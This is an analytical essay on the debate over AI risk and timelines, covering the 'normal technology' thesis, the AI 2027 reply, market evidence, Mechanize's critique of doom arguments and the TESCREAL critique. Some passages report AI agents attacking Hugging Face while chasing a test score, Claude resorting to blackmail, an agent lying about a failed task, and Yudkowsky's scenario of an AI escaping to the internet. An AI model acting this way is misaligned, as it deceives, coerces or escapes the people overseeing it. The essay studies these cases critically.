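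Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely. But they think people can use audits, monitoring, automatic shut-offs and strict limits on access to stop a capable system from gaining dangerous power. They don't plan for a world beyond that because, they say, somebody in 1780 could usefully have prepared for factories but not for computers. They also fear that drastic measures against superintelligence would do real damage if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

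Narayanan and Kapoor themselves discuss chess, which is the weak point in their argument. A grandmaster using a chess program can now hardly do better than to play whatever it suggests. They expect this to happen in few other jobs, but if it happened in many, "people using AI" would mean people approving decisions they couldn't improve.

### The reply from the *AI 2027* authors

In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Alexander and the *AI 2027* authors answer that the boldest users, not the most careful ones, determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital that wanted a sepsis tool had to hold meetings, pay millions of dollars and train its staff, whereas a doctor who wants ChatGPT can just open it. They cite a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Alexander,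 a doctor, says he and his colleagues type in treatment plans and ask whether they have missed anything.

Like the 40% figure for adults, those percentages can overstate AI's effect because they count anybody who uses it at all. A doctor who checks one plan a week with ChatGPT is counted but still sees the same number of patients. Hours of use, however, can understate the effect. *AI 2027* suggests that White House staff got the formula for the April 2025 tariffs from a chatbot, which the government denies. If they did, a few minutes of use affected trade worldwide.

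The authors also point out that their scenario depends mainly on three adopters: the AI companies, the government and the military. An AI company doesn't need a hospital board's approval and already uses its newest models. This is a strong reply, because Narayanan and Kapoor take most of their evidence from settings that have little to do with an intelligence explosion. Slow adoption in hospitals would give people more time only if AI research depended on hospitals.

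They are less convincing about cars. They note that a teenager learns to drive in a few months, and conclude that the two decades reflect how much data today's AI needs, an amount that could fall. But regulators also have to find out whether a new kind of driver is safe, which takes time however quickly it learned. The US has roughly one road death per 100 million miles driven, so a new system would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death before anyone could be fairly confident that it was no worse than human drivers.

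The authors question why today's human forecasters should already be at the limit of what is possible. In 1980 an observer might have thought professional pundits were the best possible forecasters, but researchers later found individuals who did better, and then teams who did better still. The authors agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that progress will be continuous, but they note that continuous progress can still be dangerous, just as the face of Mount Everest is continuous but dangerous to ski down.

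### What the two teams agree on

In July 2025 members of both teams spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years, and failed to find any. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who was there, then drafted a joint statement. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025), in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, define "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as the best people, and do virtually everything people can do faster and more cheaply. They agree on eleven points:

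1. Before strong AGI, AI will be a normal technology.
2. Strong AGI that arrived in the next few years would not be.
3. AI will probably soon match experts on most existing benchmarks.
4. It may still fail at everyday tasks in 2029, and strong AGI probably won't have arrived by then.
5. AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet.
6. Nobody has solved alignment.
7. Today's AI must not control critical systems.
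8. Developers should be open about safety and accept independent audits.
9. Governments need their own experts on AI.
10. The spread of AI through the economy is generally good.
11. A secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous, and governments should watch for one.

The first two points reduce the disagreement to whether and when strong AGI arrives. Narayanan and Kapoor say their view will have failed or stopped being useful if companies build and deploy it within the decade. The *AI 2027* team gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035.

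Some earlier evidence could also help show which team is right. Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI can't be developed in a laboratory alone and will need years of feedback from the world, so a new model that could learn unfamiliar jobs straight away would be strong evidence against their view. So would a sharp acceleration in progress once AI did all of AI research, which the *AI 2027* team expects. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens. The disagreement about reliability would take longer to settle. Both teams can imagine an AI in 2029 that sometimes fails to book a flight to Paris and then lies about it. The *AI 2027* team thinks such flaws will probably be gone within ten years, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to last much longer.

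High benchmark scores can't settle the disagreement between the two teams, because both expected them. Both had said results like GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 were possible by 2027 or 2028.

They also agreed that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. That forecast may already be wrong. OpenAI says its unreleased model has solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Clark (2026, *Import AI 477*) told an audience at the International Monetary Fund's October meeting to expect rapid change because AI was starting to work at the frontier of science, sometimes autonomously. Both claims come from AI companies, but if they hold up, both teams underestimated what AI would be able to do.

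### What Narayanan and Kapoor changed in 2026

In 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor kept their thesis but made its limits clearer, partly in response to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, asked whether AI really was normal. Kapoor and Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter they renamed after their essay, report that he accepts their view of the economy but not their view of the dangers. They replied in May that these had always been separate arguments. Slow adoption protects jobs, but an attacker doesn't have to retrain a workforce or wait for a committee's approval. Against attackers they rely, much as Buterin does, on resilience, meaning many separate defences spread across society.

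This is an important concession to LessWrong writers, because a rogue AI wouldn't need a committee's approval either. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were able to do so when only one organisation, OpenAI, had adopted them.

A second change concerns how long AI can work alone. In the joint statement, both teams expected that AI would be unable to operate autonomously for long periods until strong AGI arrived. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues criticised Google for hiding its instructions, which ran to thousands of lines, and for not checking whether the agents had copied existing code. But they also counted the experiment as part of "mounting evidence" that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no help.

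Then in July, Narayanan gave a talk to machine-learning researchers in Seoul. According to AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he called the framework correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one from recursive self-improvement. In 2025 he and Kapoor had said that AI would spread slowly no matter how fast the methods improved. He also said in the talk that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work, so this isn't a full reversal. But the exception is now in the first sentence of the argument, and it covers the event that LessWrong writers expect.

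Narayanan and Kapoor still doubt that the event is close. In the title of an August essay, included in their list *At a glance*, they claim that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. Agents in that study did all the engineering for two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Two cases are a small sample, and the models have improved since.

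### Firms, code and revenue

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) found it strange that people moved towards their view after being disappointed by GPT-5, because their thesis isn't about any one model. They half-jokingly call their worldview "almost tautological". A fair test of it therefore has to use data on how firms use AI, what they produce with it and what they pay.

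The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share answering yes to the same question had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months. If it keeps rising by half a point a month, it will reach 80% in just under ten years. If it follows the S-shaped curve that new technologies often follow, it will take about seven years. Either pace is much faster than the spread of electricity and much slower than the scenario in *AI 2027*. The survey counts firms that occasionally write an email with ChatGPT as users, along with firms that have automated a department.

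Larger companies have moved faster. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. The agents may still be useful, since competition may force firms to pass their savings on to customers.

Large effects should be easiest to find in programming, because programmers adopted AI early and can install it themselves. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match. If writing code is a bit over a third of the work of releasing a program, doing it 2.8 times as fast would let a team finish about 30% more programs, because people would still have to decide what to build, test it and fix it. Downloads may have lagged because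 customers don't have more time to use the additional programs.

Revenue is the best evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor. A reader commenting on AI as Normal Technology thinks they underestimate how fast AI is spreading, because AI companies' revenue has grown about as fast as any in history. OpenAI's annualized revenue was $6 billion in 2024, over $20 billion in 2025 and over $40 billion in August 2026. A September report based on unnamed sources put it at nearly $70 billion. Reuters reported, citing a source, that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Both companies are well ahead of Erdil's forecast.

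Revenue can grow this fast while productivity barely rises, because the economy is so large. The two companies' combined revenue was about $105 billion a year that summer, roughly a third of 1% of American output. If every dollar spent on AI produced three dollars of benefit, all of it in the United States, the total would be about 1% of output. Spread over three years, that would add a third of a percentage point to annual growth, and productivity growth often varies by more than that from one year to the next. Many firms are also paying for AI before they have reorganised to use it well, as factory owners once did with electric motors.

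But the two trends can't both continue for long. If revenue tripled every year for another three years, it would reach $2.8 trillion, about 9% of today's American economy. Customers would either be getting large, visible benefits for their money or stop paying. So by about 2029 the statistics should show whether AI is spreading slowly.

In July, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a four-sentence statement called "We Must Act Now", which Görgen (2026) describes in *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*. But signing a statement takes little effort, and economists usually put more trust in what people do with their money.

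### What interest rates say about AGI

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, use real interest rates (interest rates minus inflation) to infer what investors believe about AGI. People have little reason to save now if they expect to be ten times richer in 2040, or if they expect to be dead. In both cases they save less and borrow more, so lenders can charge higher interest. Share prices are harder to interpret, because a boom would raise them and extinction would make them worthless.

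In a standard model, the real interest rate is roughly

r = ρ + γg + m

Here ρ is people's impatience, g is the expected growth of their spending, γ is how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they get richer, and m is the yearly chance that everyone dies. With ρ = 1%, γ = 1, g = 2% and no risk of extinction, the rate is 3%. If expected growth rose to 30%, the rate would be 31%. If expected growth stayed at 2% but AI had a 10% chance each year of killing everyone, the rate would be 13%.

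Real rates were far from those levels when the three economists wrote, so they concluded that either AGI was a long way off or the market was badly wrong.

There is a third possibility, which is that investors think AGI is fairly likely but not certain. Consider a bond that makes one payment in 30 years. If AI has made everyone fabulously rich or killed them by then, the payment is worth almost nothing to its owner. With a baseline rate of 3%, these are the rates investors would demand:

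| Chance that AI makes the payment nearly worthless | Interest rate on the bond |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.4% |
| 33% | 4.4% |
| 50% | 5.4% |
| 90% | 11.2% |

In 2025 the US government could borrow for 30 years at roughly 2.5% above inflation. The rate would be far higher if investors were nearly sure of AGI. But nobody knows exactly what it would be without AI. If it would be 2%, then 2.5% is consistent with investors giving AGI about a one-in-seven chance. So interest rates are good evidence that most investors don't share Kokotajlo's expectations, but they are little help in judging whether investors take AGI seriously at all.

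People may also react differently than the model assumes. Narayanan said in Seoul that many people in Silicon Valley who expect AI to replace them are trying to build wealth as quickly as possible, before their skills become worthless. That expectation gives them a reason to save more, which would push interest rates down.

### Cowen's challenge to short the market

In 2026 Tyler Cowen challenged people who predict an AI catastrophe to bet against the stock market or explain why they hadn't. If the market is wrong, somebody who knows better should be able to profit. The journalist Tom Chivers replied that he mostly expects AI to boost the economy enormously, so betting against the market would usually lose money, and that he couldn't use the winnings if AI killed everyone.

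In *Mistakes in financial economics* (Marginal Revolution, 2026), Cowen answered that Chivers could keep his shares and spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options. A put gives its owner the right to sell at a fixed price, so one set far below today's price is cheap and pays out hugely in a crash. Cowen thinks most of the bad scenarios include a moment of great alarm, well before the end, when the owner could cash in. He thinks people's short positions "reveal your true soul", and he isn't impressed by worriers who own AI shares, because shares pay a normal return even if their owner is completely wrong about AI.

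Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, replies that people worried about AI mostly gave him bullish investment advice, and that "Buy Nvidia" worked out very well for him. Cowen is right that this doesn't test the prediction of doom. But a large investment in one chip company differs from owning the whole market, and it did test the claim that AI would advance quickly, which many critics had denied.

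Whether puts are worth buying depends on how many AI disasters would begin with a market crash. Suppose a put costs $1 and pays $30 if the market crashes within a year, and that a crash unrelated to AI has a 3% chance. The put returns 90 cents on average, so buyers lose an average of 10 cents. Now suppose a buyer thinks AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone over the next ten years, or about 2% a year. If every such disaster started with a crash, the yearly chance of a payout would be 5%, and the put would return $1.50 on average. If a quarter of them did, it would return $1.05. If none did, it would return 90 cents, even if the buyer was right about the danger.

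A pessimist who is right can easily have no profitable trade. Prices have to fall before the end, the bank on the other side has to be able to pay, and the winner needs time to spend the money. Yudkowsky's version fails the first condition because he mainly expected the economy to keep growing normally until everyone died. Betting on interest rates has a similar problem. If the real rate on that 30-year bond rose from 2.5% to 3.5%, its price would fall by about a quarter, and anyone who had bet against it would profit. But other investors would have to change their minds while there was still time. A pessimist could instead borrow for 30 years, spend the money and never pay it back, but few banks lend for that long without a house as security, and they require monthly payments.

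Cowen's challenge is much harder to answer for people who expect years of worsening incidents and public alarm. They ought to expect markets to panic at some point, so cheap put options would suit them. Cowen suspects they don't buy any because they don't really believe it will be that bad. He may be right about some of them, but people don't always insure against risks they believe in, as with the many who live beside rivers and have no flood insurance.

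## The charge that these beliefs come from the community, not the evidence

Cowen suspects that people who predict doom don't fully believe it. Other critics accept that the belief is sincere but think it comes from friends and employers and owes little to evidence. The founders of the start-up Mechanize compare the case for doom to theology, because they think nothing that happens before the end of the world could prove it wrong. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace both e/acc and LessWrong to a family of ideologies that they say grew out of eugenics.

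### The predictions Mechanize asks for

Barnett and Erdil, the researchers who doubted that a software explosion would get far, founded Mechanize with Tamay Besiroglu. The company's long-term goal is to automate "all valuable work in the economy", so all three would lose a great deal if governments banned advanced AI.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) responds to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training doesn't reliably give an AI the goals its makers want. They compare training to evolution, and say nobody could easily have predicted that evolution would produce people who love ice cream. They expect an AI's goals to be at least as odd, and think a powerful enough AI would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them.

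The Mechanize founders want the theory to predict something about today's AI that could turn out to be false. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand to see a murderous superintelligence first. They complain that Yudkowsky and Soares didn't foresee language models, or predict that AI this good at language and reasoning would be easy to make friendly. They also think that if AIs had alien goals, the millions of people who use AI every day would sometimes catch them plotting to kill everyone, but this rarely if ever happens.

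Yudkowsky and Soares reply that companies train a chatbot to seem friendly, so its friendliness reveals little about its goals. The Mechanize founders answer that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office might likewise be plotting to poison everyone, but nobody should think so without specific evidence.

Yudkowsky and Soares do offer some evidence in an online appendix, including Claude resorting to blackmail and Elon Musk's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". The Mechanize founders say that these are human vices, not alien ones, since Hitler was a real person. But a commenter on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, pointed out that a superintelligent human with selfish goals would be dangerous too. Another commenter replied that this is no longer Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. Both commenters are right, because AI can be dangerous even if the theory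 of alien goals is wrong.

The founders' best theoretical argument is that training an AI is more like bringing up a child than like evolution. Someone raised where everybody condemns lending money at interest will probably condemn it too. Natural selection, by contrast, can change only an animal's genes, which contain none of what the animal learns during its life. Developers train AI by gradient descent, which adjusts every connection in the network to improve its answers. A forum commenter objected that developers adjust those connections with a simple scoring rule and a standard update procedure, both of which would easily fit into DNA. Being able to change every connection doesn't help much if nobody knows what the connections should be.

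The two sides also disagree about whether developers can learn to align AI through practice. Yudkowsky and Soares say engineers get only one try at aligning an AI that could kill everyone. The Mechanize founders expect a long middle period in which AIs resemble Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world. Developers could learn from their mistakes in that period, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. LessWrong writers answer that however much people practice on weaker systems, they will not have practiced on an AI able to take over before they face the first one. How much the practice helps depends largely on how gradual takeoff is, which is what Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about.

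### Some dated predictions

Another forum commenter argued that many AI risks are matters of logic. For example, the commenter said, an AI that is bad at deceiving people has little reason to try, so we shouldn't expect to see much deception until AI is good at it. The LessWrong post *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* also defends Yudkowsky's arguments, calling his fondness for metaphor an "unfortunate quirk" that makes them look worse but doesn't make them less relevant.

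If the commenter is right, friendly chatbots are evidence against doom, though weak. Suppose someone thinks the doom theory has a 20% chance of being true. Under that theory, today's chatbots had an 80% chance of being mostly friendly, and under the rival theory they had a 95% chance. Seeing friendly chatbots should lower that person's estimate from 20% to about 17%. If the chance were 95% under both theories, friendly chatbots would not be evidence for either, and the optimists' theory would be as untested as the pessimists'.

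Yudkowsky has made some predictions that could have failed, such as his Olympiad forecast, which turned out better than Christiano's. But that forecast was about AI's abilities, and the Mechanize founders mostly complain about the lack of predictions about its goals. His 2021 expectation that the economy would grow normally until everyone died is a good example of what they object to, because anything observed before the deaths would fit equally well with a forecast that nobody will die.

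Yudkowsky was more specific on Lex Fridman's podcast in 2023. According to *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), he argued that an AI able to find security flaws would use them to reach the internet without asking anyone for help, then improve itself unobserved on somebody else's computers until it could kill everyone. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did something like the first part, but the rest remains untested. Yudkowsky deserves some credit for predicting the first part, but he hadn't given a date, so if no AI had done it by 2030, he could have said that none was clever enough yet.

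The Mechanize founders also made a prediction, writing in November 2025 that the most plausible future risks were those with precedents in existing AI, such as flattering users and reward hacking. The Hugging Face attack, eight months later, was close to reward hacking, since the agents were pursuing a test score. The founders had also called harmful behaviour rare and said that developers had made AI dramatically more controllable by fixing problems as they appeared, but more than half of the agents in OpenAI's test joined the attack.

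If such an attack had a 30% chance under the doom theory and a 10% chance under the rival theory, it should have raised a person's belief in doom from 20% to 43%. Nobody wrote down those numbers beforehand, so both sides can now say they expected something of the kind. The founders could improve on this by saying how many more such attacks would make them doubt that fixing problems one at a time works.

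Yudkowsky also gets too much credit for predicting that AI would cheat. A forum commenter showed that researchers had noticed the problem before he co-founded his institute. In a 1998 experiment, researchers rewarded a program for riding a simulated bicycle towards a target but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles.

### Who gets paid for believing what

Much of the forum discussion was about money. One reader said he found it hard to read the essay in good faith because its authors run a company that wants to speed up AI. Another replied that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute pays Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000, and that donors would probably stop giving if the two men decided AI was safe.

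Barnett and Yudkowsky both joined in. Barnett admitted that he stands to profit far more from his views than Yudkowsky does, but said he had been arguing against an AI pause since at least 2023, before he planned to start an AI company. Yudkowsky said a donor had given him cryptocurrency partly so that he could afford to change his mind, and that he had already changed his institute's mission twice.

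Barnett thinks people's friends influence their opinions much more than money does. He may be right, but this is an awkward defence, because critics of these communities complain about that very influence. In any case, a person's salary is not evidence about whether training an AI resembles evolution. Financial interests are a reason to check a claim more carefully, and they matter most when the claim is hard to check, as many claims about superintelligence are.

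### The TESCREAL bundle

Gebru used to co-lead Google's AI ethics team, and Torres is a former longtermist. In *The TESCREAL bundle*, published in the journal First Monday in 2024, they argue that seven overlapping ideologies drive the race to build AGI.

| Letter | Ideology | Main idea |
|---|---|---|
| T | Transhumanism | People should use technology to improve their bodies and minds radically. |
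| E | Extropianism | A libertarian form of transhumanism that wants growth and longer lives without limit. |
| S | Singularitarianism | Superintelligence is coming, and people should help it to arrive safely. |
| C | Cosmism | Minds should merge with machines and spread through space. |
| R | Rationalism | LessWrong's programme for thinking more clearly. |
| EA | Effective altruism | People should work out how to do the most good, and do it. |
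| L | Longtermism | Improving the very distant future is one of the most important things anyone can do. |

These critics treat e/acc as a recent addition to the same group of movements. The extropian mailing lists of the 1990s do connect e/acc to the LessWrong writers. Hanson and Yudkowsky both posted there, and admirers of e/acc claim the extropians as predecessors.

Gebru and Torres trace these beliefs further back, to eugenics. In the first half of the twentieth century, eugenicists tried to improve the human race by controlling who had children, and American states sterilised tens of thousands of people. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. Later advocates hoped to improve people through genetic technology and parents' choices instead of state coercion. Gebru and Torres call this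 a second wave of eugenics and consider transhumanism part of it.

Gebru and Torres argue that the old prejudices survived along with the old ambition. One example they give is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought LessWrong writers' worries about AI to a wide audience. In 1996 he sent the extropian list an email that claimed Black people were less intelligent than white people and included a racial slur. He apologised for it in 2023. Gebru and Torres think such attitudes help explain why AI companies build systems that harm marginalised groups while promising to benefit humanity.

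Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that doesn't depend on this history. Engineers can test a bridge because they know what load it has to carry, but nobody can test a machine that is supposed to do everything. They therefore want researchers to build systems for particular tasks. Many LessWrong writers would agree that nobody knows how to test a superintelligence for safety.

### Guilt by association

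Gebru and Torres were already using the acronym TESCREAL in 2023, when James Hughes, a left-wing transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh called the idea behind it a conspiracy theory. Hughes and Sennesh objected that it lumps together people whose beliefs contradict one another. Ozy Brennan made a similar complaint in 2024 in Asterisk, a magazine with ties to effective altruism.

The complaint is fair when critics use the label to predict what somebody wants, because the label covers both Yudkowsky, who wants to ban advanced AI, and Verdon, who opposes even a pause. The complaint is less fair when critics use the label to describe the history of these beliefs. The two men do share intellectual influences, and both think superintelligence could determine the future of the cosmos.

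The more basic objection is that an idea's origin doesn't settle whether it is true. Ronald Fisher, whose theorem Jezos and bayeslord borrow, was a committed eugenicist, but the theorem still follows from its assumptions. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed regression, which economists who dislike him still use. Similarly, the value of r in Forethought's model of AI research doesn't depend on what people posted to a mailing list in 1996.

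History is more useful for finding blind spots. Some longtermists estimate that 10¹⁶ people may live in the future. On that assumption, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a billion saves 10 million lives on average, so almost any harm to people alive today looks small by comparison. The arithmetic is correct, but what earlier planners did for the sake of future generations is a good reason to re-examine the argument. The same goes for Verdon's remark that people who stay as they are will become unfit, since eugenicists also thought they knew who was unfit.

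A shared background can also make agreement less informative. Averaging ten forecasts cancels out much of the error if the forecasters' errors are independent. But if the forecasters read the same blogs, and each pair's errors have a correlation of 0.5, their average is only about as accurate as that of two independent forecasters. (The equivalent number of independent forecasters is n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ], where n is the actual number and ρ is the correlation.) Open Philanthropy employed Cotra while she wrote her report and funded Epoch AI, whose data other people later used to correct her report.

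The funding doesn't seem to have determined anyone's conclusions, though. Barnett and Erdil worked at Epoch, then founded a company that many effective altruists detest. Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil also disagreed by decades about when AI would automate remote work.

### What podcast guests disagree about

Koçak and colleagues looked for the sources of disagreement in the arguments themselves. They released the study in December 2025 and revised it in September 2026. The revision uses nearly every episode of Fridman's podcast from 2018 to March 2026 and covers 364 appearances by guests who discussed AI's risks.

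Two language models separately summarised each guest's views and broke them into conclusions and premises, including unstated premises. A third model compared the results and made the final decision. This gave 1,943 conclusions about AI risk, of which 209 concerned extinction or similar catastrophes. The researchers then paired every optimistic conclusion about extinction with every pessimistic one, except when both came from the same guest. The models classified 82% of the 9,182 pairs as contradictory and searched for the root disagreements, which would remain if the two guests settled all the others.

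| Kind of claim | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 29% | 40% |
| What will happen | 11% | 26% |
| Present and past facts | 39% | 19% |
| What is good or bad | 17% | 11% |
| What words mean | 5% | 4% |

Guests therefore disagreed about causes and forecasts much more than one would expect from how often they mentioned these topics. They rarely disagreed about values, since hardly anyone defends extinction. For example, the models compared Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who thinks the danger is exaggerated, with Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently, and traced their disagreement to three questions: whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether good AIs could stop bad ones, and whether the usual pattern of inventing countermeasures applies when the first failure may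 leave no chance to respond.

The most common optimistic argument about capability and takeoff, made by ten guests, was that progress is narrow and gradual, with no visible route to a sudden human-level AI. Two guests said that data centres take too long to build for a fast takeover. One said, as Thorstad does, that improving a single part of a complicated system just creates bottlenecks elsewhere. Among the pessimists, ten said that self-improving AI would escape human control, and nine said that progress would outrun safety work. Some of the optimistic and pessimistic arguments are compatible, since AI could improve gradually while safety work improves even more slowly.

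Two doctoral students checked the models' work on 30 of the summaries and fully accepted 196 of 200 chains of reasoning. This tested whether the models had extracted the arguments correctly, but not whether they had found the real source of each disagreement. The method is also limited because Fridman chooses his guests, and some of them like to talk about AI much more than others.

The study can't show where the guests got their beliefs, and Koçak and colleagues don't claim that it can. A guest might have a clear belief about causes and hold it because all their friends do. One result fits the suspicion that people's surroundings matter. On similar topics, the odds of a conclusion being pessimistic rather than neutral were 55% lower for engineers in industry than for academics, and 43% lower for industry leaders. Salaries may have influenced the industry guests, but people who fear AI may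 also avoid working on it, and engineers may know something that academics don't.

### How the venue changes the criticism

Forum comments are good for finding mistakes. For example, titotal received a bounty from the *AI 2027* team. The discussion of Barnett and colleagues' essay, which a reader copied to the EA Forum in January 2026, was less productive. So many people argued about salaries that one admirer of the essay complained hardly anyone had discussed its substance. A moderator asked people to spend more time on the arguments and told one commenter that his insults broke the rules.

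In the same discussion, Vasco Grilo, who had copied the essay, offered a way around Cowen's problem of how to bet on doom. He would pay a pessimist $1,000 upfront, and if the world was still going at the end of 2034, the pessimist would pay him back $2,000, increased in line with global share prices. The pessimist gets the money while it is still useful, and comes out ahead on average if the chance of having to repay is below 50%. The other commenter was interested but hadn't agreed to any terms.

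Podcasts leave more time for argument, but guests often don't meet their opponents. Andreessen told Fridman in 2023 that the case for doom has no testable hypotheses and contradicts itself, since it involves an AI clever enough to destroy the world but stupid enough to follow a badly worded order. Yudkowsky had described his escape scenario on the same programme a few months earlier. Koçak and colleagues find that the two men disagree partly about what counts as evidence, but they appeared in separate episodes, so neither could question the other about this. Buterin and Verdon did debate each other, but they spent little of that debate on whether to slow AI down.

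People who write open letters have time to check their facts. Pinker sent Alexander his long second letter about two months after his first. Both men could also ignore points they found hard to answer, which is difficult face to face. A letter with many signatures has to be vague enough for everyone to sign, which is probably why "We Must Act Now" has only four sentences.

Posts on X leave the least room for reasons. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, accused the company on X of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism. Whether a private company should be able to restrict what an elected government does with its product is a serious question, but the answer doesn't depend on whether Anthropic's founders had ever heard of effective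 altruism.

A commenter on effective altruists' own forum also criticized them that winter. The commenter said that if money distorts the judgement of people who start AI companies, effective altruists should worry about the whole system of grants and well-paid jobs they have built around AI, especially since that system helped to train Mechanize's founders. Unlike Hegseth's insult, someone could investigate this claim by finding out who paid whom and whether the recipients' opinions changed afterwards.
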